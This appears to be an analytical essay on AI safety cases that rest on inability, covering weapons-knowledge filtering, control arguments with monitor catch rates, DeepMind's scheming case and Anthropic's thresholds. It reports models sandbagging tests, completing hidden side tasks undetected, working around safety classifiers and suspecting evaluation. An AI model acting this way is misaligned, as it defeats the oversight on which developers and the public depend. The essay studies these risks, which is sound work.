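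$$\left(0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.005\right) \times 0.5 \approx 0.0075$$

An attack therefore succeeds about 0.75% of the time, down from 50%. Repeated attempts would barely raise this figure, because the company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attempt. The agent is caught in 98.5% of attempts, so the chance that it succeeds before being caught is 0.75 / (0.75 + 98.5), which is still about 0.75%. This assumes that the shutdown works, that attacks come one at a time, and that the monitors perform as well against a real scheming agent as they did against the red team.

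In Balesni and colleagues' example, an imaginary judge accepts this level of risk, which may be reasonable for misdirected payments. But Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit for events that kill 1,000 people was one in ten million a year, and a control argument of this quality would fall far short of meeting it.

Hacking lies somewhere between the extremes of weapons knowledge and sabotage skills, because some attacks depend on particular facts about particular systems and others need only good general programming. A developer could expect removing hazardous knowledge to help against the first kind of attack but do little about the second.

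### What tests can establish

Testers mainly guard against a model doing badly on purpose by fine-tuning it on correct answers and checking whether its score rises. According to Balesni and colleagues, this works best when the training examples closely resemble the test. Such examples are easy to produce for a multiple-choice exam but much harder to produce for a task with many steps, because the model's own earlier steps soon take it into situations that the examples didn't cover.

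Tests of weapons knowledge are therefore more reliable than tests of sabotage when a model is uncooperative. This helps the shared argument, since knowledge is also what a developer can remove. But a weapons assessment involves more than an exam, and an agent that runs laboratory equipment would have to take the harder kind of test.

Balesni and colleagues also suggest testing models at regular intervals as they become more capable. If scores on dangerous abilities have risen steadily and a larger model suddenly does worse, the testers should investigate. Knowledge removal makes such a drop harder to interpret, because it is meant to lower those scores. A developer could address this by training filtered models of several sizes and comparing each with an unfiltered model of the same size, as Rathi and Radford did for medicine, but this would be very expensive at the largest sizes.

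### How long the claim lasts

In 2024, Buhl and colleagues expected only early safety cases to rely on inability arguments. For systems with much more dangerous abilities, they expected developers to argue that safeguards are effective or that the system won't use its abilities for harm. They said nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of such systems. Clymer and colleagues expect the same progression, with developers relying first on inability, then on control, and then on trustworthiness.

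Some inability arguments will probably stop holding before others. Shah and colleagues like tests for scheming because one set of them covers every harm that depends on deception, so developers don't have to think of each harm in advance. But they also expect models to pass these tests sooner than tests for particular harms, and conclude that a developer can't rely on scheming tests alone. An argument based on keeping weapons knowledge out of a model could hold longer than arguments based on either kind of test, since that knowledge doesn't have to return as the model gets better at everything else.

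Someone may put the removed knowledge back. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training that uses about a tenth of the computing power spent on pretraining. Once developments go beyond these margins, the developer has to write a new case.

Nobody has tested a removal method on that scale. For the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained, a tenth of pretraining would be 55 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as they used in their longest retraining. The one-tenth margin was only an example, and an attacker would struggle to find that much hazardous text. But a developer who publishes a model's weights and promises that it will stay ignorant is claiming far more than the experiments have shown.

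Shah and colleagues define ideal removal as making an ability take about as much effort to restore as it would take to create in a model that never had it. Filtering comes closest to this ideal, but even the ideal doesn't guarantee that restoration is hard. A capable model that already knows general biology might learn the missing part easily, just as a trained biologist would learn it faster than a beginner. Shah and colleagues also say that partial success is useful in a closed model, because making the ability harder to restore still reduces the risk.

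### An inability case under review

Google DeepMind has applied the misalignment argument to a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Phuong and colleagues (2025) argued that the model, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming. They claimed that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

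Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this case with established safety engineering methods. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, because developers tend to believe the safety cases they write. They had little contact with DeepMind during the work. Their objections mostly concern premises that any inability argument needs.

They doubt that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, and the harm required only a privileged position and a failure of the usual checks.

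These were accidents, so they don't show that a person or a model could cause such damage deliberately without being noticed beforehand. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion financial threshold for severe harm. But losses from the CrowdStrike failure were well above it, and if ordinary oversight didn't stop a mistake, it is hard to argue that it stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm.

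Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results moderately support the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. The argument depends on the second claim. DeepMind had not ruled out that the model had deliberately underperformed. It also had not defined severe harm or explained whether internal use meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

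One objection to relying on scheming inability does not apply to knowledge removal. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, as do some of the abilities that contribute to stealth, so DeepMind is working to add abilities that the safety case depends on the model lacking. Barrett and colleagues want such a case to state what observation would invalidate it. With weapons knowledge, the developer has the opposite incentive, since it is trying to keep the ability out and most of its customers will never miss it.

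Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing the case and say that its weaknesses reflect the state of the field. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or written it as an experiment, and they judged it as if it had been used for a decision. If it was an experiment, some of their criticism is too harsh.

### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases, they argue, mostly justify a finished model on the grounds that testers couldn't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and nobody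 would accept one just because it hadn't crashed in testing.

Inability arguments based on tests alone are especially open to this criticism. Knowledge removal partly addresses it. Feakins and colleagues say a safety case should include earlier decisions, such as changes to pretraining that limit a model's weapons abilities. A developer that filters its training data can explain what it did to make the model safe and use tests to check the result. Unlearning just before release addresses the criticism less well because it repairs a finished model.

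They don't think filtering can eliminate the hazard, since pretraining datasets are too large to clean completely. In their approach, the developer has to record the remaining risk, and somebody has to take responsibility for accepting it. The usual British standard is that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a filter, this would mean explaining why the developer chose a particular threshold when a stricter one would have removed more of the hazardous text, along with more of the useful biology.

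Other researchers doubt that the traditional method can be applied to AI in full. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that engineers specify what an aircraft will do before they build it, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after they have trained it. Developers also often have no agreed correct answer to test against. And a supplier may update a model without notifying the companies that have built products on it. A hospital that relied on a filtered model would have no guarantee that the next version had gone through the same filter.

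Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from engineering will be hard to apply to AI. Their worked example uses a standard diagram of claims and evidence, with the top claim that an AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Under it they place two separate hazards, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developer's goals. Each hazard has its own controls for development, deployment and the period after release. The example is only a sketch and wasn't designed to address whether the two risks can share an argument, but it shows where knowledge removal would fit. A filtering record would count as evidence under weapons capabilities, whoever was trying to use them. Under deceptive alignment, it would support only claims about harms that need the missing knowledge, so the case of the agent with the invoices would need a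 different kind of evidence.

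## Inability claims in developers' frameworks and releases

AI companies decide how to release a model partly by comparing it with capability thresholds. If the model is below a threshold, the company can justify the release with an inability argument. If the model reaches the threshold, or the company can no longer rule out that it has, the company has to rely on safeguards such as classifiers that screen requests and replies, limits on who gets access, and protection of the weights against theft.

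Google DeepMind's thresholds, like Anthropic's, cover misuse, misalignment and the automation of AI research. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level (*Path to Astra*). OpenAI therefore can't defend releasing Astra by arguing that the model lacks dangerous hacking ability.

### Four thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, in which it checks the model against four descriptions of catastrophic risk. The verdicts below come from two cards published in September 2026, the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5.

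| Threshold | What a model at this level could do | Main concern | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Misuse | Treated as reached |
| CB-2 | Stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon | Misuse | Not reached |
| Autonomy 1 | Act on its own and hide it, in a setting where people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets | The model's own conduct | Applies |
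| Autonomy 2 | Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Research ability | Not reached |

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 without changing the verdicts on CB-2 and Autonomy 2. It therefore still made two claims of inability, one about new weapons and one about research.

### Known weapons

Anthropic gave up the claim about known weapons gradually. In May 2025, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require its stronger safeguards, then called ASL-3, and it released the model with them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview. The notes say that model has likely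 crossed the CB-1 threshold.

In June 2026, Anthropic still thought the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 could give only limited help to people unable to develop such weapons on their own, though it was uncertain. It treated the next version, Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

Anthropic has stopped claiming that its models can't help a beginner, but this is a weaker position than claiming that they can. It calls its CB-1 verdict conservative and says it is difficult to be fully confident about whether a model passes the threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology exam that includes images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for experts. These are strong results, but none of them measures whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory, where the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant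 benefit on its main outcome.

Once safeguards are in place, a developer also has less reason to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic writes that it may then spend less time discussing this. That is sensible for a company that intends to keep its classifiers running, but it leaves other developers with little evidence about where the threshold is.

### New weapons

The CB-2 claim became harder to defend during 2026. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but in its card for the June models, copied online as *Claude Fable 5*, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

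For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists in biological and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with a version of the model that had no safeguards. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert, and nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

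Another exercise came closer to the threshold. Anthropic's partner Frontier Design Group paired five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the non-specialists' plans, and the best plan from a non-specialist beat one of the specialists' plans on every measure. Anthropic agrees with its partner that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this case. The specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical problems that the model missed.

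Anthropic bases its CB-2 claim on the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor calibration, and mistakes that take expertise to catch. None of these is a gap in knowledge, so removing hazardous text would do little to support the claim, and ordinary progress in reasoning could invalidate it. Knowledge removal is much better suited to CB-1, which concerns known weapons that people have already written about, but Anthropic relies on classifiers there instead.

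The testing has its own weaknesses. Even the version without safeguards refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the hazardous biology tasks. Anthropic believes that this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but the standard inability argument requires testers to bring out everything a model can do. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that the decision depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

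Anthropic has also changed the wording of the threshold. An earlier version concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of company policies. The new version requires that the model could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model could plausibly meet the old description and not the new one, so comparing verdicts from before and after the change requires knowing which description applied.

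The November models did better again. The commentator thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which people used Mythos 5.2 to write research plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Barrett and colleagues made a similar objection to DeepMind's case.

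### The model's own conduct

Anthropic accepts that the threat described in Autonomy 1 applies to Mythos 5.1 but argues that the risk is low. It does not claim that its strongest models are incapable of the behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies only partly on inability in its case on misalignment. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act without their overseers noticing. It also claims that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. In the terms of Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, Anthropic combines inability with trustworthiness and control. If the models turned out to be better at hiding their actions than expected, the case would depend more on the other arguments.

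Mythos 5.1 showed somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, and Anthropic found it among the most capable it had tested at completing a hidden side task undetected. Anthropic assessed the model's overall alignment risk as low, up from very low for Claude Opus 5 in July. It attributed the increase to its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to the model's covert capabilities.

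Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 also caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of having an aim of its own. Still, these cases show that a capable model may get around safeguards outside it.

Tests are also becoming harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were in an evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

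The dispute over Autonomy 2 is about measurement. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold because the company has seen no sustained doubling of its pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI, and because the model is not close to replacing its researchers and engineers. Days before the November release, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argues from this estimate that Anthropic cannot confidently claim to be below the threshold.

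His objection is reasonable but not decisive. The estimate is for a newer internal model, and Mythos 5.2 is from the previous generation, though he considers the two reasonably close in ability. The central estimate of 1.9 is also just below the threshold of 2, but the range extends well past it, which undermines a confident "cannot". Filtering out weapons text would not affect this claim, because it concerns research ability, which a company wants its model to have.

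### Public and restricted versions

Anthropic sells the same model at two levels of access. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is for organisations that pass a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November pair as the same underlying model. This divides users much as researchers have proposed doing with filtered and unfiltered models, but the public version still has the hazardous knowledge.

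When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, another model answers it. The older Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 handles biology. Passing a hacking request to a weaker model does use inability, because the weaker model can give only weaker help. This reasoning works less well in biology, since Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi noted that Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology and asked why Fable should need stricter biology classifiers than Opus did.

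A classifier is easy to adjust. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The model still blocks work in virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust.

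A company that had filtered its pretraining data too broadly could not correct the mistake as quickly. But a control that is easy to loosen can easily be loosened for bad reasons too, and anyone who stole the weights of any version would have Mythos. This is why Anthropic includes security against weight theft among its protections for CB-1.

Opus 5 comes closer to inability by design than any of the other releases. Anthropic avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks, and it could not chain exploits together as Mythos 5 could. Because it was weaker at this, Anthropic gave it lighter restrictions, with classifiers that triggered 85% less often than Fable's. It was still about as good at most other work.

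The advantage lasted about two months. Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity results, and Anthropic made Opus 5.5's safeguards about as robust as Fable 5.1's. In his review of Opus 5, thezvi had predicted that leaving out the training "won't work for long". It's unclear from the comparison whether general improvement closed the gap or Anthropic changed its training. In either case, Anthropic had left out practice at a skill, which a model can partly acquire through ordinary programming, whereas facts about particular pathogens should be harder to pick up by accident.

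### What companies disclose about filtering

The 2026 releases have done little to answer O'Brien and colleagues' complaint that developers don't explain their filtering.

Anthropic's account of how it trained Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one sentence on filtering, which mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". It doesn't specify what the classification looks for, how much text it removed or what effect it had. Anthropic uses the same words for Sonnet 5.5, and thezvi found no meaningful change in the equivalent part of the November card. These descriptions don't show whether Anthropic used the weapons filter that Chen and colleagues developed there in 2025 for any of these models.

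If any such filter was used, it did not leave the model ignorant of virology, since the model scored more than twice the expert average on a virology exam. Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks and security for the weights as its protections for CB-1, but does not list filtering or unlearning.

Anthropic may have good reasons to leave them off. It sells Mythos to biologists who want the knowledge, and it would gain little by claiming credit for a filter that removed only part of that knowledge. Publishing a filter's details could also show attackers which text to collect.

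Open-weight developers have a stronger motive to filter training data, since they can't rely on classifiers after release. Reflection AI released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. It has 501 billion weights and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the company's safety work as beginning with "pretraining data filtering for harmful content".

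The measures Reflection describes address other kinds of harm. It removed duplicate text to reduce memorisation, scrubbed sensitive personal information, and filtered out sexual and similar content. These steps protect privacy and make the model more suitable for general use, but they leave its knowledge of pathogens unchanged. Reflection names no filter for biological, chemical or cyber weapons, though it promises that future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms". It also tried to preserve scientific text during curation, since Beam is meant to be good at science.

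A developer can therefore truthfully say that it filters harmful content without having tried to remove weapons knowledge from its model. To assess an inability claim, a reader would need to know which subjects the filter targeted and how a filtered model compared with an unfiltered one.

### A safety case without inability

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through what a developer can argue when it can no longer claim that its model is incapable of causing harm. They assume tests have shown that the model, without safeguards, gives a novice meaningful help towards large-scale harm. The developer must then show that safeguards keep the added risk below a set level.

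The hypothetical developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens requests and replies with classifiers, checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the safeguards every 24 hours. A red team then tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. A separate team measures how hard it is to open a new account after a ban, and the developer adds the time this takes to the totals.

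The next step is to estimate whether the delay would matter to a real attacker, whom they define as a novice with less than $30,000. In simplified form, the added risk from each attacker is

$$\Delta = \sum_t w(t)\,\left[P_1(t) - P_0(t)\right]$$

where $w(t)$ is the probability that the attacker is willing to spend time $t$ on the project, $P_0(t)$ is the chance of success in that time without the model, and $P_1(t)$ is the chance with the safeguarded model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes 30 weeks alone and 20 weeks with an unrestricted model. If getting past the safeguards takes 12 weeks, the attacker is better off without the model. If it takes 4 weeks, the model still saves 6.

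The developer repeats the evaluation throughout deployment and has to be able to fix a problem before the risk crosses the limit. The paper uses one month as a placeholder for how long a fix takes. The estimates of attackers' patience and chances of success come partly from expert surveys, so the final number could be badly wrong even if the red team works well.

The case also assumes that the model behaves in the evaluation as it will in deployment, which would be false if a misaligned model were only pretending to share its developer's aims. Developers who do not rely on inability to protect against misuse therefore still need some assurance about how the model itself will behave.

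### Why open weights matter most

Most of the safeguards in this case do not protect a downloaded copy of the model. Refusal training does stay with the weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. The developer also can't meet a one-month deadline for repairs once other people have the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues limit their case to models that customers use through the developer's interface. They mention an alternative argument, that open-weight models could offset the danger they pose by making society more resilient, but leave it out of scope.

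Reflection makes a comparative argument for Beam. It rates the model's effect as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, meaning that Beam does not materially change the balance between attack and defence or add to the threats from comparable open-weight models. A model could receive this rating while being quite capable of harm, if similar models were already available.

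Beam knows a lot of biology. On an exam on routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, it answered 48.5% of questions exactly right. The median expert biologist scores below 33% on questions matched to their expertise. Beam ranked eighth of the 13 open models Reflection compared, the lowest of which scored 43.2%. The exam does not test dangerous knowledge, and Reflection cautions that it can't show whether a model would give harmful assistance.

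Comparing Beam with existing models is a fair way to judge its release, since those models would still be available if Beam were withheld. The comparison works less well as a rule for the whole industry. If each developer has to show only that its model adds little to what is available, a series of small increases could take open-weight models past a level of capability that no developer would have released in a single step.

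Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests, the model declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are for the model as released, before any modification.

Open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones, which gives governments and laboratories some time to prepare. In May 2025, Anthropic for the first time could not rule out that a model would give serious help with known weapons. If open-weight models are less than 18 months behind, the strongest of them had reached that level by November 2026. To claim more than that such a model is no more dangerous than the others, its developer has to make it unable to help, even after strangers have retrained it.
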